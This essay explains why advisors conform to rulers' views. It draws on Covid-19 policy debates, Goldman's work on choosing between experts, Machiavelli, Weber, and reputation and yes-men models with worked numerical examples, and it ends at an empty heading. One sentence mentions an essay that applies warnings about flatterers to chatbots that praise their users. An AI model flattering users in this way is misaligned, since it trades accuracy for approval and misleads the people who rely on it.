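# Why advisors tell rulers what they want to hear: expert advice when the ruler cannot judge competence

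## Advisors, rulers and what a ruler cannot judge

Rulers rely on advisors who know more than they do. A prime minister facing an epidemic, or a president considering a war, has to decide which experts to believe, reward and keep, but usually cannot check the substance of their reports. Economists and political scientists treat this as a problem of incentives. If a ruler has little but their own opinion to judge advice by, an advisor can gain by agreeing with that opinion, even when the ruler sincerely wants the truth. Philosophers have worked on the related problem of how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts.

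A British decision from the Covid-19 pandemic shows the difficulty. On 20 September 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson joined a video call with scientists who disagreed with one another. According to the briefing pack, *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), the question was whether the government should intervene now, and if so, how. In *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures* (2020), the epidemiologist John Edmunds argued for an immediate two-week lockdown, or "circuit breaker". Cases were doubling every seven or eight days. Only about 7% of the population had caught the virus, yet around 50,000 people had died, so if it spread through the other 93%, it would kill around half a million.

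Sunetra Gupta, a theoretical epidemiologist at Oxford, disagreed in a note in the same pack. She argued that nobody could measure how close the country was to herd immunity, because no reliable marker showed who had been exposed and because people differ in how easily they catch the virus. She added that comparisons between places suggested immunity was already helping to keep infections down. Instead of restrictions on everyone, she proposed protecting vulnerable people while immunity built up among those at low risk.

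To choose between these notes on their merits, Johnson needed to know whether the 7% figure was sound and how much variation in susceptibility matters. He is a classicist by training. Barker's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes notes in which Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific advisor, described him as "bamboozled" by scientific material. It is unknown how much of either argument Johnson followed that evening. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, also pressed for a circuit breaker that month, and the minutes on which The Week's *Revealed* is based show that Johnson overruled it. England went into a second national lockdown on 5 November.

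Johnson is the *principal*, the person who makes the decision and relies on advice; a principal who governs is a *ruler*. Edmunds and Gupta are *advisors*. The principal's *prior* is what he or she believes before hearing the advice, expressed as a probability or an estimate. A *signal* is imperfect evidence that an advisor or a principal has privately seen, such as an epidemiologist's reading of data that would mean little to anyone else in the room. *Competence* is the accuracy of an advisor's signal, and the principal cannot observe it directly. *Feedback* is later evidence of what was true, which someone can use to check the advice. Johnson got some feedback when infections kept rising that autumn, which counts against the idea that immunity was doing much to contain them. But the figure of half a million deaths was for a policy of letting the epidemic run, and no government followed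 that policy to the end, so nothing could confirm or refute the figure.

Under Bayes' rule, you update your belief in a claim by taking the odds you gave it beforehand and multiplying them by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a ruler thinks it 60% likely that a lockdown is necessary, which is odds of 3 to 2, and an advisor reports that it is unnecessary. If the advisor gets such questions right 80% of the time, that report is four times as likely when the lockdown is unnecessary as when it is necessary. The odds drop to 3 to 8, a probability of about 27%. If the advisor is right only 55% of the time, the same report lowers the probability from 60% to about 55%. Whether the report should reverse the ruler's opinion or barely change it therefore depends on the advisor's competence, which the ruler cannot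 see.

### What a non-expert can go on

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Alvin Goldman gave the question its standard modern form in *Experts* (2001). In his version, a novice hears two experts contradict each other, lacks the time or ability to become an expert, and needs a justified way to decide which to trust more.

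A ruler in this position has six things to go on:

- the advisors' track records
- their credentials
- the agreement of other experts
- signs of bias
- the quality of the arguments
- the fit between the advice and what the ruler already thinks

Goldman examines the first five but excludes the last by defining a novice as someone who either has no opinion on the matter or does not trust their own opinion enough to use it.

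In experts' arguments, Goldman separates *exoteric* statements, which an outsider can check, from *esoteric* ones, which only someone inside the field can. Johnson could have checked Edmunds's arithmetic. If 50,000 deaths came from 7% of the population, the other 93% would produce roughly 660,000, the same order as the half a million in the note. But the 7% itself was esoteric, and the estimate depended on it. Goldman says a novice who can't follow the details may still infer that one expert knows more if that expert answers every objection and the other never manages a reply. But practised debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer smoothly, and a novice who knows too little cannot tell whether a confident reply addresses the objection or changes the subject.

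Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when the number of experts who agree is a poor guide for a novice. Once the novice has taken one expert's opinion into account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A disciple who always agrees with a guru therefore adds nothing, and neither does a colleague who agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when the guru is wrong. Scientists do criticize one another, so Goldman thinks a novice will often have grounds to presume some independence. Even then, a small group of independent, reliable experts can outweigh a larger group that takes its views from a few leaders, and a ruler may be unable to tell which group is which. Consensus advice can make this harder. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the UK Covid-19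 Inquiry, records that more than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's work during the pandemic, while SAGE's role was to supply a single consensus view. A minister cannot tell from that view alone how many of the scientists reached their conclusions independently.

Credentials are a form of the same evidence, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those experts consider basic. Credentials from an unsound field are therefore unsound too. Credentials also often fail to distinguish between the people in a dispute. Edmunds and Gupta were both professors of epidemiology at leading universities, so Johnson could infer that each was worth hearing, but not which of them was right.

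Evidence of bias is easier for an outsider to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who paid for a study can therefore help a novice judge how far to trust it. This test stops working when both experts have an interest in the conclusion. The problem is worst when a whole field shares a bias, such as a common need to make its findings look strong to funders, because the other experts the novice might consult share it too.

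Goldman considers track records the most promising way for a novice to judge experts. Almost nobody can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such questions right in advance must know something, and a novice can tell this without learning any astronomy. Experts with proven records can also vouch for others and train successors. Credentials and consensus are therefore better evidence in fields where somebody has at some point checked predictions against events, while without such checks the novice has no starting point for judging experts.

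Rulers often face questions of that second sort. A new virus or a particular war comes once, and people argue about the record afterwards. Edmunds argued in his note that Britain's slow response in March 2020 had cost many lives. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief aide at the time, said in a statement that the BBC reported in November 2025 that experts that spring had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions and had advised against serious restrictions. Anyone judging "the scientists" by their track record in September 2020 would first have had to decide which scientists and which questions to count. Rulers also have to act on advice before they can judge the advisor by results. The sociologist Max Weber, in a text that *The Anthropology of the State* reprints, remarked that laypeople can judge an official's expertise only by experience, and therefore only after the official has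 served.

The ruler's remaining option is to rely on their own view of the question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, calls trying to settle an expert dispute for oneself "extremely unpromising", since training gives the experts a large advantage, and Goldman agrees. Scientists routinely do something similar, though, when they gauge a colleague's authority partly by comparing the colleague's claims with their own beliefs. A ruler can make the same comparison but lacks a scientist's knowledge of the subject.

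It still makes some sense for a ruler to judge advisors by whether they agree with the ruler's opinion. If that opinion is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, competent advisors will agree with it more often than incompetent ones, so agreement is some evidence of competence. The ruler can also check for agreement immediately, on every question, when the other five kinds of evidence are unavailable.

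### Machiavelli and Weber

Chapter 23 of Machiavelli's *The Prince* (1513) is about flatterers. Machiavelli argues that a prince can guard against flattery only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him, but that if everyone may speak the truth to him, he loses their respect. He therefore advises the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on matters the prince raises. The prince should question them about everything, then decide alone. If he discovers that one of them has held back the truth, he should show his anger.

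Both halves of this assume abilities that an ignorant prince lacks. He has to recognize wise men in order to choose them, and he needs feedback to discover who misled him. Machiavelli recognizes this difficulty and concludes that "a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised" (in one translation). He argues that several counsellors will give such a prince conflicting advice, each serving his own interests, and that the prince will be unable to reconcile the advice or see through the counsellors. The one exception he allows is a prince who hands everything to a single prudent man, who would soon take his state from him. Machiavelli's claim is too strong as a general law, since Goldman's eclipse example shows that a person with no knowledge of a subject can sometimes identify those who have it. The claim holds up better for decisions where feedback comes late or never.

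Weber, writing four centuries later about modern officialdom, thought rulers' ignorance was permanent and had little to do with their personal gifts. In *Bureaucracy*, he argued that the political master is a "dilettante" facing an "expert", whether that master is a king, a parliament, an elected president or a voting public. The Russian czar's ministries fought each other with long written submissions that the czar could not assess. To use expert knowledge without giving up power to the experts, rulers therefore set up councils in which specialists argued in front of one another and kept each other in check. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never attended his ministers' formal sessions and governed by writing comments in the margins of their papers.

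Johnson's video call belongs to this tradition. Weber would not say how well the method works in general, but the czar's experience suggests that rival experts help most when the ruler can tell who is winning the argument. Weber also observed that even a monarch who understands little can easily replace an inconvenient or overly independent official, because other people are always waiting for promotion. Only officials with private means can comfortably risk dismissal. An advisor therefore has to deal with a ruler who is poor at judging advice but can easily reward or punish the people who give it.

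### Four reasons for telling a ruler what he wants to hear

*Conformity* means reporting something closer to the principal's view than the advisor's own evidence warrants. Conformity or praise is *sycophancy* when it serves the advisor's standing at the expense of accuracy. Advisors can conform for quite different reasons that look much the same from the outside, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

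An advisor may flatter a ruler simply to be liked, which works if the ruler enjoys it. The old handbooks for princes describe this kind of flattery. Genealogies of Modernity's *Steering Clear of Sycophants* discusses Machiavelli alongside Erasmus, who disagreed with him about most things but warned princes against flatterers just as firmly. It also applies the warning to chatbots that praise their users.

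An advisor may instead want a different decision from the one the ruler would take if fully informed. Someone who favours a war that the ruler is already inclined to fight tends to supply reasons for it. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models such advice as *cheap talk*, meaning advice that takes no effort or money to give and that nobody can verify when it is given. The ruler wants the decision to match the facts, and the advisor wants it shifted by some fixed amount. Suppose the evidence calls for 10 days of restrictions and the advisor would like 13. If a false report would move the ruler to 14 days, the advisor gains by lying, because 14 is nearer to 13 than 10 is. If the only believable lie would move the ruler to 20, the advisor does better by telling the truth. The advisor stays honest as long as the shift he wants is less than half the distance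 that a lie would move the decision. This holds even if the ruler is not vain and knows exactly how biased the advisor is.

Advisors may also keep quiet or agree because they fear being punished for bringing bad news or seeming disloyal. The ruler who punishes them may be vain, but could just as well be insecure or worried about a coup.

The remaining reason, and the most important for what follows, is that advisors agree because the ruler will take agreement as a sign of competence. An advisor can have this reason without caring about being liked, wanting a particular decision or fearing any punishment beyond a poor reputation. The advisor only needs to want the ruler to think well of his or her judgement, when the ruler has few other ways to assess it. Machiavelli's prince can say that the truth does not offend him, and mean it, and this may well drive off the flatterers. But an advisor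 whose evidence contradicts the prince's view still has to consider that the prince will think the advisor is probably wrong, and may doubt his or her competence as a result.

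## Why agreement looks like competence

How much standing an advisor loses by contradicting a ruler depends on how sure the ruler is and how often advisors are wrong. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents a model that gives the size of this loss for newspapers and their readers, but the argument applies to anyone who reports to an audience that cannot check the report.

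The model has two possible states of the world. Suppose a lockdown is either necessary or unnecessary, and the ruler initially believes there is a 70% chance that it is necessary. A high-quality advisor sees the truth and reports it. A normal advisor gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, and can report either that signal or its opposite. Half of all advisors are high quality. Advisors know which kind they are, but the ruler doesn't and must judge them by the report alone. Advisors don't care whether there is a lockdown. They only want the ruler to think they are likely to be high quality.

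Suppose that every advisor reports honestly and the ruler thinks there is a 70% chance that a lockdown is necessary. The ruler then expects a high-quality advisor, who is always right, to say "necessary" 70% of the time. A normal advisor will say it 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 for correct signals when a lockdown is necessary, plus 0.3 × 0.2 for mistaken signals when it isn't). High-quality advisors therefore agree with the ruler slightly more often. After an agreeing report, the chance that the advisor is high quality rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.62), or about 53%. After a contrary report, it falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.38), or about 44%.

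This happens because mistakes pull a normal advisor's reports towards an even split, so an answer the ruler thinks unlikely comes more often from people who make mistakes. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper that announces the discovery of cold fusion. A reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor information or judgement.

In the example, an honest contrary report lowers the ruler's probability that a lockdown is necessary from 70% to about 21%. The advisor's reputation gets worse even though the report changes the ruler's mind.

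### How a normal advisor can hide

A normal advisor with contrary evidence therefore has a reason to suppress it. But normal advisors can't all suppress it every time, because then only high-quality advisors would ever contradict the ruler, and a contrary report would prove quality. The incentives balance when agreeing and contradicting earn the same reputation, which requires normal advisors to agree with the ruler as often as high-quality ones do. If normal advisors reported honestly, they would agree 62% of the time and contradict the ruler the other 38%. To match the high-quality advisors' 70%, they have to reverse 8 of every 38 contrary signals, or about 21%.

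| Report | High-quality advisor | Normal advisor, honest | Normal advisor, reversing 21% of contrary signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the ruler | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Contradicts the ruler | 30% | 38% | 30% |

The general formula in the paper gives the same answer. If θ is the ruler's prior and π is the accuracy of a normal advisor, the share of contrary signals that normal advisors reverse is

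(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π],

which here is 0.08/0.38. The share rises with the ruler's confidence, from 9% at a prior of 0.6 to 29% at 0.75. It falls as normal advisors get better: with a prior of 0.7 and an accuracy of 90%, it is about 12%. The proportion of high-quality advisors doesn't appear in the formula at all, so even a small chance that an advisor is excellent gives the others a reason to imitate excellence.

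Without any feedback, 21% is the best case. Normal advisors could also ignore their evidence and say "necessary" at random 70% of the time, and the ruler couldn't tell. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that even a slight chance of feedback rules out these worse outcomes. Their formula applies only when the prior is weaker than the normal advisor's signal. If an advisor shared the ruler's prior of 0.9 and had a signal that was right 80% of the time, the advisor would think the ruler was probably right whatever the signal showed.

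In the example, reversing signals lowers a normal advisor's overall accuracy only from 80% to 78%. The damage looks small because the ruler is usually right. But when the ruler is wrong, and most needs an advisor, a normal advisor now says so 63% of the time instead of 80%. A ruler who understands the incentive will discount agreement somewhat, so that it raises the probability of being right from 70% to 92% instead of 95%, but discounting can't recover the evidence the advisor held back.

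An advisor may shade reports even when nobody is vain or corrupt, and may be worse off for being able to do so. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that when high-quality sources are rare enough and bias would otherwise persist, a rule forcing newspapers to report honestly would leave readers no worse off and make the newspapers better off, since readers would pay more for honest reports. A newspaper can't get this benefit by promising honesty, because once it has a story that contradicts what readers believe, it gains by dropping it. The result applies to an advisor only if the advisor shares in the value of good advice, for instance through fees. It can also fail where high-quality sources are common, because honest reporting would then hurt mediocre sources by helping the audience identify them.

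Outright reversal is a simplification, because an advisor can mislead a ruler without stating anything false, by choosing which facts to mention and whose word to trust. The paper opens with three news reports that differ in this way, all about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The *New York Times* added that Iraqis disputed the death toll. Al Jazeera reported that the only bodies at the city's hospital were civilians.

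The restriction to yes-or-no reports matters more, because when advisors give numerical estimates, a bold figure can be a sign of competence. Advisors may also agree for the sake of pay rather than reputation, if their pay depends on a manager's own opinion.

### Feedback and competitors

If the truth is sure to come out, a false report reveals that an advisor is normal, because high-quality advisors never make mistakes. A true report raises the chance that the advisor is high quality from 50% to about 56%. A normal advisor who shares the ruler's prior of 0.7 and has just seen a contrary signal thinks it 63% likely that the ruler is wrong. With certain feedback, this advisor's expected standing is about 35% (0.63 × 56%) from reporting honestly and about 20% from reversing the signal. Without feedback, the figures are 44% and 53%. Reversal gains 9 points if the truth stays hidden and loses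 about 15 if it comes out. If the advisor values standing in proportion to these percentages, honesty is the better choice once the chance of feedback is above roughly 38%, so the ruler doesn't need to check every report.

This predicts little bias in forecasts that people can soon compare with events. For example, when weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people act on weather forecasts, so they might care more about accuracy there than in politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked at American football, where fans care a great deal but usually have little at stake. They compared the picks of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often, whereas editors trying to please local readers should have favoured both New York teams.

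Both findings fit the model, but neither compares the same forecasters with and without feedback. Forecasting rain also differs from assessing a foreign army in many ways besides the speed of feedback. The findings show that experts can resist their audience's expectations when results come quickly, but they are weaker evidence that slow results cause bias elsewhere.

A competitor can supply feedback too. In the model, one newspaper reports a story first, and the others then learn the truth. When each of the others cares only about its own reputation, it reports honestly, so the more of them there are, the more likely readers are to hear that the first paper was wrong. With enough independent competitors, the bias disappears. But if one owner holds all the papers and they share one reputation, the others always confirm the first report, because contradicting it would reveal that the whole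 group was mediocre. Adding more papers then makes no difference. Similarly, five agencies that answer to the same chief may give a ruler no more feedback than one would.

To test the effect of competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro used recordings of local television news from 58 large American media markets in the 30 days before the 2000 presidential election. They scored each station on how far it departed from giving George W. Bush and Al Gore equal speaking time, from 0 for equal time to 0.25 when only one candidate spoke. The average score was about 0.006 lower, or a third of a standard deviation, for each additional station broadcasting local news in a market. This difference hardly changed when they allowed for region, population and income.

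The result is suggestive at best. Competitive markets may differ from others in unmeasured ways, and the score counts imbalance in either direction, whether or not it matched what local viewers believed. Equal time is also not the same as accuracy. The theory behind the test assumes that competitors learn the truth for certain, which a ruler's other advisors seldom do.

Mixed audiences offer a different kind of protection. If half of a newspaper's readers lean one way and half lean equally far the other way, the paper gains nothing by slanting its reports, because whatever pleases one half disappoints the other. But each side can also choose a paper slanted its own way. An advisor to a divided cabinet has the protection of a mixed audience, which an advisor to a single ruler lacks.

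### Do people judge evidence this way?

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran the best-known experiment on the question. They picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, with one showing that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither result always had the better method.

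The students then rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. When Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people, the scores were higher overall, but each side again rated the study that supported its view higher. Supporters gave 4.0 to the study that found deterrence and 0.8 to the one that didn't, while opponents gave them −0.6 and 2.3.

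Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, but this claim has held up less well. Their students estimated how much their own opinions had changed, and all of them saw mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly gave 686 people different combinations of studies and found that opinions moved, if at all, in the direction of the evidence. According to the paper's *Errata*, people who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up more supportive of the death penalty than those who read two against. The difference was 0.68 points among initial supporters and 0.23 among initial opponents, though the latter may be due to chance. Still, people can evidently think poorly of an unwelcome study and move towards its conclusion anyway, like the ruler in the model who accepts a contrary report but thinks less of the advisor.

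Scientists also rate studies partly by their results. For *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, according to a summary in the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied whether the experiment was well or badly designed and whether it found telepathy. Both groups gave better ratings when the result matched what they already believed. The sceptics did so somewhat more, though that difference could easily be due to chance. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) found that prior beliefs influenced psychologists' ratings of invented studies more than students'.

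*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun 1998) describes another experiment, in which Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues before showing them studies. They too preferred the studies that agreed with them, and those with strong beliefs did so more. Nobody had a lifelong attachment to these beliefs, so wounded pride is a less likely explanation. The model also predicts the stronger preference among people with strong beliefs.

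Psychologists usually call such results bias, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that they fit rational updating equally well. If you have good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder, you should suspect a mistake in a study that finds otherwise. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even when the two sides move further apart, they need not be irrational.

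An implausible result is a reason to suspect hidden flaws in a study, but a reader who knows everything relevant about the method should rate it the same whatever the result. The Stanford students read a description of each method along with criticisms of it, and some of their comments are hard to defend as suspicion of hidden flaws. MacCoun quotes a supporter of the death penalty who praised the researchers for using "a carefully selected group of states". When the same design gave the opposite result, another supporter complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". The contrast looks like bias, because the design had not changed. Rulers usually know less than the students did, since they see an advisor's conclusion and little of the work behind it. Rational suspicion of hidden flaws is therefore a more plausible explanation for rulers, and it is also harder to correct.

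To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a question on which a rational person learns nothing about a source from its agreement. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2024) uses such a question. Participants estimate a quantity, such as a crime rate, by giving a median, the figure they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source then tells them that the truth is above or below that figure. Participants should think a reliable source was equally likely to send either message, and so was an unreliable one, so neither message should change their opinion of the source. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this corresponds to a prior of 0.5, at which agreement does not make a source seem more reliable.

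Thaler's participants nevertheless trusted sources more when the message suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. So people are biased beyond what rational updating explains, although the experiment doesn't show how much bias and rational updating each contributed to the older findings. A working paper from April 2026, *Sorting Fact from Fiction*, suggests that the bias is greater on more complex topics, and that higher cognitive ability sometimes makes it worse. Because the bias adds to the effect of rational updating, a real ruler probably rewards advisors for agreeing more than the model predicts. An unusually open-minded ruler would be free of the bias, which comes from wanting to be right, but would still reward agreement because of rational updating.

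### Trusting like-minded sources

A ruler who gets no feedback may not learn which advisors to trust, even after years of comparing their reports with his or her own thinking. Surveys of the public suggest this difficulty, since conservatives and liberals differ widely in which news sources they trust. In a 2002 survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of American conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News reported, against fewer than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, it was fewer than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. Bauder's *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources* describes a more recent Pew survey covering 30 news sources. Only *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal* had more trust than distrust among supporters of both parties.

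*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) shows how such a split can last indefinitely among people who reason almost perfectly. In the model, a person faces a long series of questions and never learns the answers. On each question, the person forms a rough view and then hears a source's report. Over time, the person learns how closely the reports track their own views and uses this to estimate the source's accuracy. The person's one mistake is to believe that their own reasoning has no political slant, when it has a small one.

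Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy as the correlation of someone's views or reports with the truth, and bias as their correlation with a political position that is itself unrelated to the truth. In the simplest version, the trust that a person ends up placing in a source is

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy.

People with no bias of their own end up trusting every source exactly as much as it deserves. Suppose a ruler reasons poorly, with an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.15. The ruler correctly places a trust of 0.7 in an unbiased advisor with an accuracy of 0.7. But a like-minded advisor with an accuracy of only 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 gets a trust of 0.3 + (0.15 × 0.7)/0.2, or about 0.83, so the ruler prefers the much worse advisor. If the ruler had an accuracy of 0.6 and the same bias, the like-minded advisor would get about 0.48, and the ruler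 would choose the more accurate advisor.

The ruler's accuracy matters so much because someone who knows that their own judgement is poor expects even an excellent advisor to agree with them only slightly more often than chance. They therefore treat a little extra agreement as strong evidence that an advisor is good, but a shared bias can easily produce it. A ruler who admits to knowing little but assumes that their errors are random will therefore put too much weight on agreement. In the model, people who are also unsure how good their own reasoning is can become overconfident in it, because they take their sources' agreement as confirmation.

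Gentzkow and colleagues assume that people think themselves unbiased, which may seem extreme. They argue that people couldn't learn which sources to trust without some standard they believe in, and that their main results hold even if people admit to a small bias. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of the actual split in trust arises this way.

In the later model, unlike the 2006 one, hearing a wide range of sources may leave misplaced trust unchanged or make it worse, and competition between news outlets can make them more biased. The results differ because competitors in the 2006 model discover and publish the truth, and the audience can treat their reports as feedback. In the later model, the audience also has to judge the competitors, using the same slightly biased reasoning. Adding an independent advisor therefore helps a ruler who can tell when that advisor has proved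 a colleague wrong, but a ruler who can't may trust whichever of the two agrees with him or her more.

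## When pay and promotion depend on the boss's opinion

The advisors in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model get their evidence without effort and care only about their reputation. Most real advisors have to work for their evidence, and a principal who wants them to work hard has to reward them for it. This is fairly easy when results are visible, as in sales. When nobody can measure the quality of a report, the principal has to base the reward on their own judgement, which is called *subjective evaluation*. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that when bosses use subjective evaluation to make workers work, they also give them a reason to conform to the boss's opinion.

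Suppose a boss wants to know how many months a project will take. The boss has a rough private estimate and asks a worker to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can only check the worker's report against the rough estimate, so the worker's pay has to depend on how close the two are.

Pay that falls as a worker's report gets further from the boss's estimate rewards careful work, provided workers simply report their evidence. The boss's estimate and the worker's evidence both track the truth, so a worker with better evidence will usually land closer to the boss. Suppose the boss's estimate has a variance of 2, meaning that the square of its error averages 2. A careful worker's evidence has a variance of 1, and a careless worker's has a variance of 4. The squared gap between the report and the boss's estimate then averages 3 for the careful worker and 6 for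 the careless one.

The trouble starts when the worker gets some idea of what the boss thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. Suppose a careful worker's evidence points to 10 months, but the worker also has the impression that the boss's estimate is 6 months. The error in that impression has a variance of 1. Apart from this evidence, neither of them has any reason to think one figure more likely than another.

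An honest worker should give the glimpse some weight, because the boss knows something about the project. As an estimate of the truth, the glimpse has a variance of 3, which combines the boss's error with the error in the glimpse itself. The worker's own evidence has a variance of 1, so it should get three times the weight, and the best estimate is (3 × 10 + 6)/4, or 9 months.

The glimpse is the better guide to the boss's estimate, with a variance of only 1. The worker's evidence now has a variance of 3, because it differs from the boss's estimate by both the worker's error and the boss's. The weights are therefore reversed, and the report most likely to match the boss is (10 + 3 × 6)/4, or 7 months. Moving from 10 to 9 is a sensible use of evidence, but the further move to 7 is conformity, which the boss's pay scheme rewards.

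The glimpse also makes careful work much less valuable to the worker. When a worker who has it tries to match the boss's opinion, the average squared gap is 0.75 after careful work and about 0.86 after careless work. Careful work therefore reduces the gap by only about 0.11, compared with 3 without the glimpse. To make careful work as attractive as before, the boss would have to multiply the reward for closeness by 28. A careless worker who knows roughly what the boss thinks also comes much closer than a careful worker who doesn't, so an ambitious worker may do better to study the boss than the project.

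### Why the boss can't correct for it

Even a boss who understands all this can't work backwards from the report to the evidence. The boss knows how the worker weighted the two figures, but not what the worker glimpsed of the boss's opinion. Suppose the boss's estimate is 7, and the worker reports 7. The worker may have found evidence for 10 and thought the boss believed 6, or found evidence for 4 and thought the boss believed 8. These are equally likely, and the boss can't tell which happened.

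The boss can still learn something from the report. The table gives the variance of the boss's final estimate when the boss optimally combines the report with their own figure. Without a worker, the variance is 2.

| Worker | Honest best estimate | Report meant to match the boss |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (variance 1) | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| Careless (variance 4) | 1.49 | 1.90 |

A careful worker who tries to match the boss removes only a sixth of the variance and is less useful than a careless but honest one. Paying workers for reports close to the boss's opinion encourages careful work but distorts the reports. A flat salary removes the reason to conform, but also the reason to work hard. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. In the example, this depends on how careless a salaried worker becomes. If the variance of the worker's evidence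 rose to 10, even an honest report would leave the boss with a variance of about 1.83, and the careful conformist would be the better choice.

Prendergast also concludes that conformity is likely to lead to more centralized decisions. The table suggests one reason. If asking a worker is as bad for the boss as an extra 0.5 of variance, it is still well worth asking a careful, honest worker, but not a careful conformist, so a boss with only conformists to ask might as well decide alone.

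The same problem may help explain some rigid rules in large organizations. In *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993), firms worry that supervisors will reward their favourites. They respond by making pay depend less on performance and by allocating rewards through bureaucratic procedures, even though they know these procedures sometimes reward the wrong person. They could instead check on the supervisors directly, but one drawback is that the supervisors might become yes-men themselves.

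### Bosses who announce their opinions

In *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks this account misses something important about real yes-men. A boss in Prendergast's position should hide their opinion for as long as possible, because once workers know it they can repeat it, and rewarding them for agreeing with the boss no longer encourages any work. A boss who compares workers' reports with one another should also try to stop the workers from talking to each other. But bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear and encourage their subordinates to talk to each other.

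Hanson offers two explanations. Bosses may want to show that they are dominant and have their subordinates' full cooperation. They may also have bosses of their own, who judge them in the same way. If a manager's opinion differs greatly from those of all their subordinates, a senior executive may conclude that the manager is incompetent. The manager is therefore safer if the subordinates know to agree. It also helps to look open to dissent, since a manager who openly demanded agreement would seem incompetent too. The senior executive could probably see through this, but may not want to, perhaps because they hired the manager.

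Hanson's explanations are plausible, but he gives no data to support them. His objection also doesn't remove the incentive to conform, which is even stronger when a worker knows exactly what the boss thinks. But it does cast doubt on the assumption that bosses always put good evidence first. Rulers often have innocent reasons to reveal their opinions. They have to campaign for office and defend their policies in public, so their advisors may learn what they think long before anyone asks for a report.

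### Contracts and competition

If the problem comes from how a boss pays for advice, a better contract might solve it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that Prendergast's trade-off disappears when the boss chooses the best possible contract. Under what they call integrity contracts, workers make an effort and report truthfully, and the outcome is as good as if the boss could observe everything.

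In the example, the boss could do something like this by asking the worker for both figures, the evidence and the glimpse, and promising to calculate the best match from them. A worker who honestly reported 10 and 6 would be paid as if the report had been 7, but the boss would learn that the evidence showed 10. The boss could then raise the reward for closeness until careful work was worthwhile, without giving the worker any reason to misreport the evidence.

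However, a worker who reported 7 and 7 would receive the same pay. Since honesty neither lowers nor raises the worker's pay, even a slight fear of annoying the boss could lead the worker to misreport. The boss also needs to know how accurate both figures are to weight them correctly. And the scheme still rewards workers for finding out what the boss thinks, because a better glimpse makes the calculated match closer. It could work for a boss who can commit to a formula and whose opinion of the worker affects nothing else. Few advisors to a ruler work under those conditions, since the ruler also decides whether to promote them.

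Competition for promotion can create yes-men by itself. Cummins and Nyman (2013) model a contest that rewards the highest-ranked employees, each of whom gathers private information and uses it to make an investment decision. The contest can lead employees to make decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. Individual contracts reduce the problem, but they are harder to use where promotion is the main reward, because giving a post to one official usually means refusing it to another.

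### Sunflower management

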